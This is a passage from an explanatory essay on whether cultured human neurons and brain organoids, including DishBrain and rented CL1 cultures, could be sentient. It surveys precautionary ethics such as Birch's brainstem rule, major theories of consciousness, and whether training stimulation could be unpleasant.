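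A later brain-imaging study suggests the opposite. For *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy controls. They looked for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active together when people daydream or remember. Only eight isolated hemispheres had little enough damage in these regions to analyse, but as a group they showed the network's typical positive correlations. The usual negative correlations with other regions were weaker than in the controls.

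Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues note that its connectivity can persist in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and even in coma. If so, finding it in an isolated hemisphere is only slight evidence of awareness. The brain-scan and EEG results can both be correct, because the scans track slow changes in blood oxygen and can show regions active together while the electrical activity looks like sleep. The EEG result seems stronger, though neither establishes nor rules out awareness.

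Sceptics can argue that if cortex that spent years in a child's head falls into a sleep-like state when isolated, an organoid, whose cortex is immature and never had a body, seems less likely to be aware. *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, a letter by Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, gives a reason to be careful with such comparisons. A temperature of 40°C is a fever in a person but normal in a bird, and a brain measurement may likewise mean something different in tissue unlike ours, which is a bigger problem for organoids than for a child's hemisphere.

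The study also suggests why the isolated cortex slows down. The healthy hemisphere lost its connections to the other hemisphere too, but it kept its input from the thalamus and brainstem and did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of input from these structures. This supports the argument that organoids lack essential parts of a brain more directly than the argument that they need a body.

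Whether engineers could compensate for the missing deeper structures depends on what those structures do. Bayne and colleagues consider whether they trigger consciousness in the cortex or are part of its physical basis. If they are a trigger, something else, such as electrical or chemical stimulation, might do the same job. If they are part of the basis, stimulating the cortex would not replace them. Chips already stimulate cultures, and the Johns Hopkins group wants to supply dopamine and serotonin. Nobody has shown that either can wake isolated cortex, but its sleep-like state may not be permanent.

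### "Not now" and "never in a dish"

The argument from immaturity supports only the claim that neural cultures feel nothing now, because engineers are trying to add each missing feature. The argument from removed tissue goes slightly further, because if a piece of adult cortex feels nothing, growing an organoid to the same size and maturity would not be enough to make it feel.

The argument from embodiment comes closest to showing that neural cultures could never be conscious, but it applies only to tissue that stays isolated. Croxford and Bayne do not claim to have ruled out consciousness even in isolated tissue. They think organoid research may well produce the first synthetic conscious systems, but that these are unlikely to be isolated "islands of awareness".

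Some sceptics make a conceptual objection that would apply at any stage of development. Nestor and Wilson argue that equating organised electrical activity with sentience is a "category mistake", a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose example was a visitor who sees a university's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. This is a good criticism of anyone who treats brain waves as feelings, but it does not show that tissue with brain waves cannot feel. Nestor and Wilson themselves allow that bioengineering may partly overcome organoids' present limits.

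The case that today's cultures feel nothing is therefore much stronger than the case that no culture could ever feel anything. Today's cultures lack most of what we find in conscious brains, and the disconnected hemispheres suggest that even well-developed cortex may not be conscious on its own. None of the arguments shows that a larger, more organised culture with a rich connection to its surroundings would feel nothing.

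### The complaint about misdirected oversight

Many sceptics also think discussing sentience does harm. Harris and colleagues argue that dramatic stories about conscious "mini-brains" draw attention away from more ordinary problems that need it. They sort the risks of combining organoids with AI by the evidence for them. They class contaminated cell lines, tumours from transplanted cells, biased algorithms and disputes over patients' data as "observed" in related fields. They class consciousness as only "possible", which they define as having no evidence for or against it.

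They fear that rules based on such a possibility could waste regulators' time, bring unjustified moratoriums and delay useful treatments. They would prefer stronger protection for animals that clearly can suffer. Nestor and Wilson add that exaggerated claims have led to burdensome regulation before, as in embryonic stem cell research. They want scientists to drop the term "organoid intelligence" because it encourages such claims.

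Part of this complaint is convincing, since a moratorium on all neural organoids would delay medical research to protect tissue that probably feels nothing. Researchers share the blame for the hype, as the dispute over the word "sentience" in the DishBrain paper's title showed.

But a complaint about priorities would have the same force if some cultures did feel, so it is not evidence about whether they do. The two concerns also do not always compete. A requirement to record the stimulation a culture receives would help an inspector worried about unsafe closed-loop software as well as one worried about suffering. Harris and colleagues themselves accept a limited role for speculation in identifying early warning signs and guardrails. They say that concerns about consciousness would call for action if several independent signs of it appeared together.

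## The case for precaution before there is proof

Advocates of precaution want protections to begin as soon as sentience becomes a realistic possibility, without waiting for several signs of consciousness to appear together. They can agree that today's cultures probably feel nothing and still think developers should prepare for a culture that can feel.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch gives the fullest version of this view in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He and Heather Browning had already argued for a precautionary approach to organoids in a 2021 article. Birch also led the review that persuaded the British government to cover octopuses, crabs and lobsters in its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022.

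### From uncertainty to a duty

The argument has five steps:

1. If a being is sentient, it has moral status, so people should not make it suffer without good reason.
2. Reasonable theories disagree about which neural tissue can be sentient, and a decisive test may never exist.
3. Developers will therefore have to decide how to treat some cultures without knowing whether they feel.
4. Treating a sentient culture as unfeeling could cause serious suffering, while a cheap protection for an unfeeling one wastes little.
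5. So once there is a realistic possibility that a culture is sentient, developers owe it at least the cheap protections.

In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) defends a stronger version of the first step, in which all sentient beings have moral standing and nothing else does. The argument here depends only on the claim that all sentient beings have moral standing, so someone who thinks embryos or human tissue matter for other reasons can still accept it.

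To support the second step, Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, lists five positions that he thinks scientists should take seriously in practical decisions. They range from the view that sentience requires brain mechanisms found only in primates to the view that midbrain mechanisms are enough and that insects may have something equivalent. He leaves out views on which a spinal cord alone could feel, or even a kidney organoid has some form of consciousness, because he thinks the evidence does not support them. This keeps precaution from spreading to all living tissue, though people who hold the excluded views will object.

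The fourth step draws on cases like Kate Bainbridge's, which Birch discusses at the start of his book. At 26 she developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and became unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious. When she could communicate again, she described how frightening it was when staff suctioned her through the mouth, and said she had held her breath to escape the pain.

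Bainbridge's case shows how much harm a mistaken presumption can do, but it is a poor guide to how likely the mistake is with a neuron culture. She had already lived 26 years of conscious life and still had cycles of sleep and waking, while a layer of cortical neurons on a chip has no history of conscious life.

### Sentience candidates and the brainstem rule

Because sentience cannot be known for certain, Birch proposes a different threshold for taking precautions. He calls a system S a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies "a realistic possibility of sentience in S that it would be irresponsible to ignore" and is rich enough for "the identification of welfare risks and the design and assessment of precautions". A system can be a candidate even if it is unlikely to be sentient. Deciding what would be irresponsible to ignore is partly a value judgement.

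He has a lower category, "investigation priority", for systems that fall short of this standard. A system belongs there if further research could plausibly qualify it as a candidate and if people already affect it in ways that might then call for precautions. He includes spiders and nematode worms.

Birch rejects size as a threshold for organoids because he counts even bees as candidates for sentience. He looks instead at the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord. The midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, contains part of a network that keeps the rest of the brain awake. On all five of his positions, a patient whose brainstem has irreversibly stopped working can no longer feel anything, which is why doctors may take organs from such patients if they are registered donors.

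Researchers still disagree about whether the midbrain itself produces experience or only activates the cortex. Neither side has much reason to think today's organoids feel anything, because they typically lack a working brainstem.

This agreement leads to the brainstem rule, under which a neural organoid is a sentience candidate if it "develops or innervates a functioning brainstem" that "regulates arousal and leads to sleep-wake cycles". Innervating a brainstem means growing nerve fibres into it. A "functional equivalent", even an artificial one, would also count. In his book, Birch specifies that an equivalent would have to regulate arousal, support sleep and waking, register the system's bodily needs, rank them and coordinate responses to them.

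An organoid that meets the rule counts as a candidate for sentience, though it might still feel nothing, and one that does not meet it might qualify on other grounds. These limits make the rule easier to defend, but they also mean that a laboratory cannot use the absence of a brainstem as proof that its tissue is safe to ignore.

Researchers have already taken a step in this direction. In one experiment Birch describes, organoids grown for a year sent fibres into a piece of mouse spinal cord and made nearby muscle contract. He imagines a later version that uses a living mouse brainstem. Under his rule, that preparation would be a sentience candidate regardless of the organoid's size.

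The lack of a body may be a reason to doubt that an organoid could feel pain. *Neural Organoids*, a philosophical assessment of organoid sentience, notes that current cortical organoids lack nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damage. Birch responds that the brain's pain pathways can become active in adults without any physical stimulus, as in phantom pain, so an organoid that grew similar pathways might have them triggered unpredictably. Phantom pain shows that pain does not require a current injury. It is weaker evidence that the pathways would produce pain in tissue that had never had a body, because the adults in his example grew up with one.

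### What proportionate protection means

According to Birch, it is reckless or negligent to create risks of suffering for a sentience candidate without considering which precautions are proportionate. He gives four tests for proportionality. A precaution must be permissible in principle and must reduce the risk enough. It must be reasonably necessary, so it fails if a less harmful one would also reduce the risk enough. It must also be consistent with how we handle comparable risks, such as those to laboratory animals.

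He wants panels of ordinary citizens to apply these tests after hearing the evidence. Scientists can tell a panel what an organoid contains, but they have no special authority to decide how much medical progress would justify a small chance of suffering.

Birch thinks two measures deserve debate for organoids that become candidates. A government could ban that type of organoid, for a fixed period or indefinitely, while still allowing simpler ones. Or it could license the research as it licenses animal experiments. He and Browning suggested using Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 or a law modelled on it. A laboratory would have to explain why it could not use a simpler organoid, and an ethics board would weigh the expected benefits against the risk of suffering.

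Animal researchers must refine their methods to reduce suffering. A licensing board might require the same of organoid researchers, but Kataoka, Niikawa and colleagues point out in *Beyond consciousness* that this is difficult if nobody can measure an organoid's welfare. A vet can give an injured mouse a painkiller and see whether it stops guarding the wound. An organoid has no such behaviour to observe, so the board might not know what would make the tissue feel better.

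### Stronger and weaker versions

Metzinger wants a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at, or knowingly risks, "synthetic phenomenology", his term for consciousness in artificial systems. Evolution has already produced suffering in vast numbers of animals, and he fears that engineers could cause a second "explosion" of it. He argues that nobody can calculate this risk without a good theory of consciousness or suffering, so taking it is unethical. He would pair the ban with research on suffering, whose findings might justify ending the ban early or extending it.

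The word "knowingly" leaves a large gap in the ban, because a company convinced that its product cannot feel would be exempt even if it had never looked into the question. As Birch notes, a drunk driver can believe that he is driving safely and still be reckless. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) raises a different objection, that the proposal rests on a category error.

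Another approach is to increase protection as the tissue develops. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp (2025), in *When to create embryos or organoids for research*, treat moral status as something that can come in degrees, depending on capacities such as sentience. They review when these capacities might appear in a human fetus:

| Weeks of gestation | Development |
|---|---|
| About 8 | Touch sensitivity begins |
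| About 23–24 | Pain pathways from the thalamus reach the cortex |
| Before 28 | Conscious pain remains unlikely |
| About 33 | The brain begins to distinguish consistently between painful and harmless stimuli |

A regulator could require little at the earliest stages and more at each later one. In 2019, the philosophers Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu made a similar proposal for organoids, with no extra regulation until an organoid resembled the brain of a 20-week fetus. Birch objects that the 20-week threshold relies on contested estimates. Some researchers would treat a fetus as potentially sentient from 12 weeks, when the first known fibres from the thalamus reach the tissue beneath the developing cortex. He hopes organoid research will eventually improve our understanding of fetuses, rather than the other way round.

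Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, propose the most easily triggered form of precaution. They say we should treat an organoid as conscious if we are unsure whether it is and treating it as unconscious may harm it. They then ask what kinds of experience it could have. According to a summary on Disabled World, the limits on experiments would depend on the organoid's physiological state, neural structures and cognitive functions, and on the stimuli it responds to.

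Assuming that an organoid is conscious is less drastic than it sounds, because the assumption does not settle how to treat the organoid. If it could have only neutral experiences, with no pleasure or pain, its claim to moral consideration would be uncertain. Kataoka and colleagues observe that ethicists writing about organoids have rarely discussed such rudimentary consciousness, although it may be the kind an organoid could most easily have.

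### A rented culture and a future assembloid

These approaches give different results for a culture that a customer rents on a CL1 today and for an assembloid that someone might build later, with cortical tissue joined to a small working brainstem and alternating sleep-like and wakeful states.

| Approach | Rented CL1 culture | Future assembloid |
|---|---|---|
| Birch's brainstem rule | Does not make it a candidate | Makes it a candidate, so panels should consider licensing or a targeted ban |
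| Metzinger's moratorium | Not clearly covered | Not clearly covered, but forbidden if extended to living tissue |
| Graded protection | Little or none, because the relevant structures are missing | More protection as those structures mature |
| Acting as if conscious | Assume consciousness, then ask what it could experience | Assume consciousness, with more reason to consider pain |

Metzinger wrote about "post-biotic" systems and artificial hardware, so it is unclear whether his proposed ban covers neurons on a chip. But his reasons have little to do with the material. If developers knowingly risk creating suffering, it makes no obvious moral difference whether they use silicon or cells.

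The approaches lead to different conclusions about the CL1 because they require different amounts of evidence. Niikawa and colleagues consider uncertainty enough to justify precaution. The version Kataoka and colleagues describe requires a reasonable basis for thinking the tissue is conscious, which a flat layer of cortical neurons hardly provides. Birch's rule doesn't cover the culture either, because the box's life support keeps the cells fed but does much less than a brainstem.

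A sensible scheme of graded protection would have to depend on a culture's structures and functions, because its age is a poor guide to its development. A CL1 culture can live for up to six months, or about 26 weeks. If regulators counted weeks from when the cells became neurons, the culture could pass the age at which a fetus's pain pathways reach the cortex. But it has no thalamus and no pain pathways, so it never reaches that stage of development.

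The disagreement about the assembloid is mainly over what to do. An extended moratorium would stop a laboratory from building it. Under a licensing system, a board could approve it for a study of a serious disease and refuse it for a computer game. Someone who acted as if it were conscious would still need to work out whether its experiences could be unpleasant.

The CL1 culture might still count as an investigation priority, since people stimulate it for hours and plan more complex successors. Birch also argues that rules on artificial sentience should "run ahead" of what current technology requires. A provider of neural cultures could apply this idea by recording how much random stimulation each culture receives, limiting long sessions of it, and asking customers to test their code on a simulator first. These measures would cost little, and a company could adopt them without admitting that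 its cultures might feel.

### What commerce changes

Commercial use does not make an individual culture more likely to be sentient, but it increases the number of cultures at risk if the sceptics are wrong. If 1,000 units each needed a new culture every six months, they would use 2,000 cultures a year. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that this type of culture is sentient. The expected number of sentient cultures is then:

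2,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.2 a year

This average is misleading, because cultures grown in the same way on the same chips are likely to be alike. If they are, there is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that none of the 2,000 feels anything and a 1 in 10,000 chance that all of them do. A laboratory with 20 cultures would run the same risk of being wrong, but if it were wrong it would harm a hundredth as many.

Metzinger emphasises that a small number of people could determine the quality of life of far more conscious systems. He also suggests that artificial suffering could become commercially attractive if it made systems learn faster. A customer using neural cultures might try many kinds of feedback and keep whichever produced the best score. If an unpleasant signal worked best, the customer would select it without intending to hurt anything, and the software would repeat it after every wrong answer.

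Commercial projects may also have weaker justifications. A board might accept some risk to test a dementia drug on human neurons, because no computer chip can replace them. It would have less reason to accept the same risk for fraud detection or a game, which conventional computers already handle.

The disposal of cultures is harder to judge. Throwing away a culture that feels nothing harms nobody, and if a culture suffers constantly, a painless death might even be good for it. Disposal would be a serious harm if the culture had pleasant experiences to lose or some interest in continuing to live, either of which would require more than a capacity for pain. A company that routinely replaces cultures when their performance declines, without investigating why, may also lose evidence of distress.

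The people best placed to look for that evidence also have a financial reason not to. Finding signs of sentience could lead to licensing, restrictions on customers or a ban, and a company that never looks can truthfully say it has found none. Birch proposes licensing companies whose work creates even a small risk of artificial sentience, with the licence tied to a code of practice. He suggests that the code should include independent review and immediate publication of any behaviour that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal. He wrote this proposal for AI, but companies working with neural cultures have the same conflict of interest. In a Kyoto University announcement about *Beyond consciousness*, co-author Tsutomu Sawai says that the commercialisation of organoids needs further investigation.

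Advocates want to act early because an established industry is hard to reverse. Birch compares the situation to the 1950s, before farmers raised fast-growing chickens in vast warehouses. Governments could have prevented that system then far more easily than they could dismantle it now. The comparison helps explain the urgency, but nobody has shown that cultured neurons can suffer, whereas chickens clearly can.

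### Does precaution forbid too much?

Critics worry that a small chance of terrible suffering could justify banning almost anything. A simple version of the precautionary argument would require a protection whenever:

p × H > C

Here p is the probability of sentience, H is the harm the protection would prevent, and C is the cost of the protection. If we can set H as high as we like, even a tiny p will justify a very expensive measure. The same reasoning could then apply to a kidney organoid or a skin sample.

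Birch avoids this result by considering precautions only when there is a realistic, evidence-based possibility of sentience. He also denies that proportionality reduces to a cost-benefit calculation, because people disagree about how to value the costs and benefits. But someone has to decide what counts as realistic, and his critics could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. The objection applies more strongly to Niikawa and colleagues' approach, because we may never be completely certain that a piece of neural tissue is unconscious. They would have to rely on the tissue's limited range of possible experiences to keep the restrictions modest.

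### Costs to patients and animals

Step 4 of the argument depends on protections placing little burden on research. Kataoka and colleagues cite the philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki for the objection that wrongly attributing consciousness to organoids could restrict research and harm human welfare in the long run. Keeping a log of stimulation would hardly delay a treatment, but a ban on brainstem assembloids might, because the models that most resemble a brain may be the most useful for studying its diseases. Advocates therefore cannot justify a moratorium on the grounds that record-keeping is a small burden.

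Excessive caution could also harm animals. If ethics boards made organoid research too difficult, scientists might return to mice, which almost everyone accepts can suffer. Birch therefore wants the same boards to review both kinds of research where possible. When a project could use either a mouse or an organoid that is only a candidate for sentience, a consistent board might prefer the organoid. Birch also thinks governments should consider banning the more harmful animal experiments that organoids can replace.

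Medical organoids can spare animals from experiments, which is a strong reason to avoid a blanket ban on them. This reason gives much less support to commercial computing, since a culture that plays Doom does not replace an animal experiment.

### Removed tissue and insects

Another objection is that precaution for cultures would oblige us to protect many other things. Tissue that surgeons remove from a patient's brain is the easier case, because it has no working brainstem and so the brainstem rule does not cover it. Birch accepts scepticism as the default on whether such samples are sentient, and does the same for ordinary cortical organoids for the same reason.

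Insects are a harder case for this approach. Birch accepts that adult insects are sentience candidates and proposes licences and welfare codes for companies that farm them. Niikawa and Sawai similarly say, in a 2022 Kyoto University announcement, that their framework could apply to fetuses, animals and even robots. Being a candidate only means that people should discuss which protections are proportionate, and those for a fly need not be the same as those for a dog. Some people will still see this breadth as a reason to reject the whole approach.

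The comparison with insects limits what advocates can ask for today's cultures. A bee has at least as many neurons as a CL1 culture, and it has a complete brain that combines its senses, bodily needs and movements. Only the most inclusive of Birch's five positions expressly allows for sentience in insects, but that is enough for him to treat bees as candidates. By his account, cortical tissue without a working brainstem is not enough for sentience under any of the five. It would be hard to justify strict welfare rules for a flat layer of neurons in a country that has none for farmed insects.

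## What theories of consciousness imply about neural cultures

Birch's five positions differ over which parts of the brain are necessary for sentience. A theory of consciousness tries to explain what those parts do that gives rise to experience, so people can also apply it to tissue that was never part of a brain. The leading theories differ so much that two people can agree on every fact about a culture and still disagree about whether it has experiences.

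This section applies each theory to the same three cases. The first is a flat closed-loop culture, a layer of cortical neurons whose activity controls a game, as in DishBrain or on a CL1. The second is a present organoid, which models one brain region and has no connection to a body or machine. The third is a larger assembloid that does not exist yet. It would have tens of millions of cells, a thalamus and several areas of cortex, and would receive signals from touch sensors as it grew, but it would have no brainstem.

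### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a system's capacity to integrate information. A system integrates information when its parts affect one another so thoroughly that the whole carries information the separate parts do not. Tononi calls the amount of integrated information Φ (phi), and the theory holds that any system with Φ above zero has some experience.

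In the original version of IIT, Φ is found by considering every way of dividing a system in two and measuring how much the two parts influence each other. Φ is the value for the division where they influence each other least. Two CL1 cultures running separate programs do not influence each other, so Φ for the pair is zero. A rack of 20 such units is therefore not one conscious subject, even according to IIT.

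In *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, Montoya and Montoya (2023) assess DishBrain against four theories, although DishBrain's cells formed a flat layer rather than an organoid. They conclude that its Φ was above zero and that IIT therefore allows it to be conscious. As evidence, they cite the dense connections between the cells and how their firing changed with events in the game.

They also say that Φ was high, but they inferred this from firing and performance without calculating it, and that evidence does not support the claim. In later versions of IIT, a network in which signals only travel forwards has a Φ of zero, even if it plays Pong well.

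Calculating Φ, the measure of integrated information, exactly for a neural culture is infeasible because there are too many ways to divide the cells into two groups. For n cells there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 511 for ten cells and a number with more than 60,000 digits for 200,000 cells. But neurons in a dish form many loops, so it is reasonable to guess that their Φ is slightly above zero.

What IIT implies about neural cultures also depends on the version of the theory. According to Montoya and Montoya, the original version placed human consciousness in the network that links the thalamus and cortex, and ruled it out in a single cortical area. A flat layer of cortical neurons is at best a single area. The current version, IIT 4.0, does not specify a brain region.

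*Brain Organoid Computing* (2025) describes IIT as the only widely acknowledged theory on which present organoids are conscious to some degree. But Birch points out that the full theory also appears to apply to kidney and heart organoids, or to parts of them if the parts are more integrated than the whole. It therefore gives little reason to single out neural tissue. Under IIT, the larger assembloid would probably have more experience than the other two cases because its regions would influence one another.

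According to *Illuminating consciousness*, brain-imaging measures of integrated information correlate with levels of arousal from coma to wakefulness, though critics have called integrated information theory pseudoscience. The correlation supports the claim that integration matters in human brains much more strongly than it supports the claim that everything integrated has experiences.

### Broadcasting, feedback and self-monitoring

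According to global workspace theory, consciousness requires a particular architecture. A brain has many specialised systems, such as those for perception, memory, evaluation and movement, which do much of their work unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it crosses a threshold and a central network broadcasts it to many of these systems at once.

Montoya and Montoya find a minimal form of attention and movement control in DishBrain, but no long-term memory or value system, so they conclude it does not meet the requirement. The lack of long-term memory is a weak reason, since people with severe amnesia are conscious. A better reason is that a sheet of similar cells has no specialised systems to receive a broadcast.

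An organoid that models one region has the same problem. Wood and colleagues accept this, but argue that unguided organoids and assembloids could develop the right architecture. They treat synchronised activity across a wide network as a step towards broadcasting. But slow waves also spread across the cortex in deep sleep, when people often experience little or nothing. Broadcasting requires that other systems can use a specific piece of information, such as which sensor someone touched. The larger assembloid could meet this requirement if its regions had different functions.

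Engineers might supply the missing systems in software. Many supporters of the theory define the workspace by what it does, so a culture that drew on a computer's memory could form part of one. In that case the conscious system would be the tissue and computer together.

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires less for consciousness. When someone looks at a scene, a first wave of activity passes from the early visual areas to areas that control action. Lamme holds that this wave is unconscious. In his view, experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones and the exchange combines separate features into a coherent scene.

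Lamme describes recurrent processing as sufficient for consciousness. Cultured neurons form loops, so on a loose reading of his theory almost any culture would qualify. A strict reading seems closer to what he means. It requires loops that combine the features of something perceived, which a loop between neighbouring cells does not do. Montoya and Montoya rely on the strict reading when they see only the forward wave of processing in DishBrain, because the culture has no cortical layers or complex areas. A present organoid also fails on this reading, since it has nothing to perceive. The larger assembloid is a more serious candidate, because its cortical areas could process touch in stages and send signals back.

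According to higher-order theories, a conscious system must keep track of its own states. Someone consciously sees red, for example, only if their brain also represents itself as seeing red. Many supporters think the prefrontal cortex does this. In Hakwan Lau's version, the brain must distinguish sensory activity that reflects the world from noise. There is no evidence that a flat culture or an organoid does anything like this. On these theories, more cells and better sensors would not make an assembloid conscious if it had no monitoring system.

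Montoya and Montoya nonetheless say that "a very basic form of creature consciousness" in DishBrain cannot be ruled out. They base this on a distinction between kinds of consciousness, and the higher-order requirement does not support it. Some theorists who emphasise the prefrontal cortex do allow for simpler experience. According to Birch, Joseph LeDoux now ties the most distinctively primate part of the prefrontal cortex only to the most cognitively demanding kinds of consciousness.

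### Prediction and basic feeling

Active-inference accounts build on the free energy principle, which DishBrain's developers used to design its feedback. The principle is meant to cover any self-organising system, including a bacterium, so an account of consciousness has to add a further condition. One proposal, which Friston has defended, is that a conscious system models the future consequences of its own actions.

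Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* that an agent planning this way compares possible sequences of actions by how likely they are to lead to outcomes its model treats as improbable, and by how much it would learn from each.

DishBrain gives no evidence of planning. Its cultures could improve by reacting only to the current ball signal, without predicting where the ball would be next. An unconnected organoid has no actions to plan. The larger assembloid might qualify if engineers let it act as well as sense, and on this account that ability would matter more than its size.

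Other theorists place the most basic feelings in the brainstem, especially the midbrain. Birch cites Björn Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms as examples, while Antonio Damasio emphasises both the midbrain and parts of the cortex. On a typical version, feeling begins when midbrain circuits combine information about an animal's needs and its situation, and the cortex adds detail. On this view, cortical tissue alone could not feel, whatever its size. Even the larger assembloid would need a working brainstem or an equivalent, which is the condition in Birch's brainstem rule.

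Midbrain theories imply that having the right type of cell is not enough to produce feeling. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes midbrain organoids in which a better supply of nutrients encourages dopamine-producing neurons to develop, but this tissue has no bodily needs to register and no behaviour to coordinate. If these theories are right, engineers who wanted to avoid creating feeling would have to monitor what they connected to a small midbrain organoid more closely than how large a cortical one grew.

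### How much weight the verdicts deserve

In the table, an asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the theory's core requirement. The other verdicts follow the published assessments by Montoya and Montoya, Wood and colleagues, and Birch, and in *Brain Organoid Computing*.

| Theory | Core requirement | Flat closed-loop culture | Present organoid | Larger assembloid with sensory input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
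| Integrated information | Parts that form an integrated whole (Φ above zero) | Some experience | Some experience | Probably more experience* |
| Global workspace | Broadcasting to many specialised systems | No | Unlikely | Possible |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback from later to earlier sensory areas | No | No* | Possible* |
| Higher-order | A system that represents its own states | No | No* | Unlikely* |
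| Active inference | A model of the consequences of its own actions | Unlikely* | No* | Possible if it can act* |
| Brainstem and midbrain | A working midbrain or an equivalent | No* | No | Not without a brainstem |

Several theories allow for consciousness in a more advanced assembloid, but only if the tissue acquires a specific organisation, which growth alone may not produce. Wood and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that almost all current theories predict that consciousness will probably develop in organoids. Their one exception is the temporal theory of consciousness, which requires input from the body and its surroundings.

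Croxford and Bayne doubt that anyone should rely on a single theory here. They cite a review that counted 22 neurobiological theories of consciousness, none of which is generally accepted. Tononi and Christof Koch defend IIT by starting from truths about experience that they consider self-evident. Croxford and Bayne reply that these are not self-evident, and that biologists do not establish theories this way. They want researchers to start with a tentative list of conscious beings, use it to improve the theories, and then use the theories to correct the list.

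Someone who is unsure which theory is right could instead weigh them all:

P(experience) = P(T₁) × P(experience | T₁) + P(T₂) × P(experience | T₂) + …

Here P(T₁) is the probability that the first theory is true, and so on. If someone gives the full version of IIT a 5 per cent chance of being true and thinks every other theory rules out experience in a flat culture, they should give the culture about a 5 per cent chance of having some experience. They should also give a kidney organoid about the same chance, which is a reason to ask whether 5 per cent was too high. Croxford and Bayne would not base precautions on such a figure, because they require a suspicion that rests on assumptions experts broadly share.

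### The advantage of living neurons

People who doubt that a computer program could be conscious often object to the hardware it runs on. In John Searle's biological naturalism, consciousness is a biological feature of the brain, much as digestion is of the stomach. On this view, simulating a brain would no more produce feeling than simulating a stomach would digest food.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, describes Milinkovic and Aru's argument that consciousness may require a style of computation that brains have and conventional digital systems lack. This computation is hybrid, combining discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes, such as shifts in voltage. Processes at every scale, from ion channels to whole networks, also shape one another, whereas engineers design digital hardware so that a program runs the same way on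 different machines. Finally, the need for energy constrains what living tissue computes.

A neural culture largely meets these conditions because it consists of living neurons. The objection that software cannot be conscious because it only simulates ion channels, synapses and metabolism does not apply to a culture, which has real ones.

Patel and colleagues report that researchers needed an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers to model how one type of human neuron, a pyramidal cell, turns inputs into outputs. When they removed the effects of one kind of receptor, a single layer was enough. The result shows that neurons are far more complex than the units in an artificial network. Critics of biological naturalism can also cite it, because software could model the cell's behaviour.

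The advantage of neural cultures over silicon as candidates for consciousness is easy to overstate. Living neurons might be necessary for experience but not sufficient, as the cerebellum and surgically removed brain tissue suggest.

Biological theories also differ in how much biology they require. If the chemistry of individual cells is what matters, a CL1 culture has the right material. If experience depends on an organism that keeps itself alive, the culture falls short, because a machine feeds it and removes its waste. Milinkovic and Aru allow that a non-biological system could be conscious if it computed in the right way.

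A large AI model can do far more than a neural culture, but it runs on hardware that some theorists think cannot support experience. A culture is made of living neurons, so it avoids that objection, but it can do very little. People who think experience depends on organisation should therefore give the culture's living cells much less weight as evidence of experience than biological naturalists do.

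### Could a training signal be unpleasant?

A culture that had experiences might still be unable to suffer. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* suggests that, if organoids can have experiences at all, the first ones would be neutral.

IIT's implications for neural cultures matter less in practice because, as Birch observes, Tononi's group has not yet offered a theory of valence. Midbrain theories treat good and bad feelings as fundamental, but they imply that today's cultures are not conscious. Someone who uses IIT to argue that a CL1 culture has experiences therefore needs a separate argument that those experiences could feel bad.

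During training, DishBrain's cultures came to miss the ball in Pong less often when a miss led to unpredictable stimulation. If an animal changed its behaviour to avoid a stimulus, we would suspect that it disliked the stimulus.

Active inference might seem to support this suspicion. In the version Patel and colleagues describe, an agent avoids outcomes that are "improbable or undesirable" under its model, and a single quantity measures both. Some theorists further propose that experiences feel bad when free energy rises and good when it falls. If they are right, unpredictable pulses would tend to feel bad to any culture that felt anything.

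But an experience can be unpleasant without being unpredictable, or the reverse. A dentist's drill hurts even when it arrives exactly as expected, and people enjoy jokes with endings they can't predict. The DishBrain results also fit the proposal poorly. Silence after a miss disordered the cells' firing more than noise did but produced less learning. If disorder in the firing measures displeasure, the cells learned more from the less unpleasant signal.

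Learning cannot settle the matter either, because it depends on the difference between two signals and not on whether either is good or bad. Reinforcement learning shows this clearly. A program estimates the value V of a situation s from the reward R it expects next and the value of the situation s′ that follows:

V(s) = E[R + γV(s′)]

E means the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a task continues indefinitely, and each success earns 1 and each failure earns 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes success earn 0 and failure earn −1. If γ is 0.9, this lowers the value of every situation by 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the ranking of situations stays the same, and so does the best behaviour. We could describe a program trained on the original rewards as working for rewards and one trained on the lowered rewards as avoiding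 punishments, even though both should learn to do the same thing.

The culture's improvement at Pong shows that the regular burst and the random noise affected it differently, but not whether the noise was unpleasant, the burst was pleasant, or the culture felt neither pleasure nor displeasure.

The cultures have no known value system, as Montoya and Montoya point out, so nothing in them is known to register that an input is bad for them. This is the best reason to think the noise was only a training signal, and ordinary changes in connections can explain why it affected their play. If a future culture had a value system, its developers would have reason to worry about regular pulses as well as random ones, since predictable stimulation could also be unpleasant.

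### What dopamine would show

Dopamine looks like a more natural reward than electrical pulses. In animals, many dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. This resembles the prediction error in reinforcement learning:

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

When δ is positive, things have turned out better than the program predicted, so it becomes more likely to repeat what it did.

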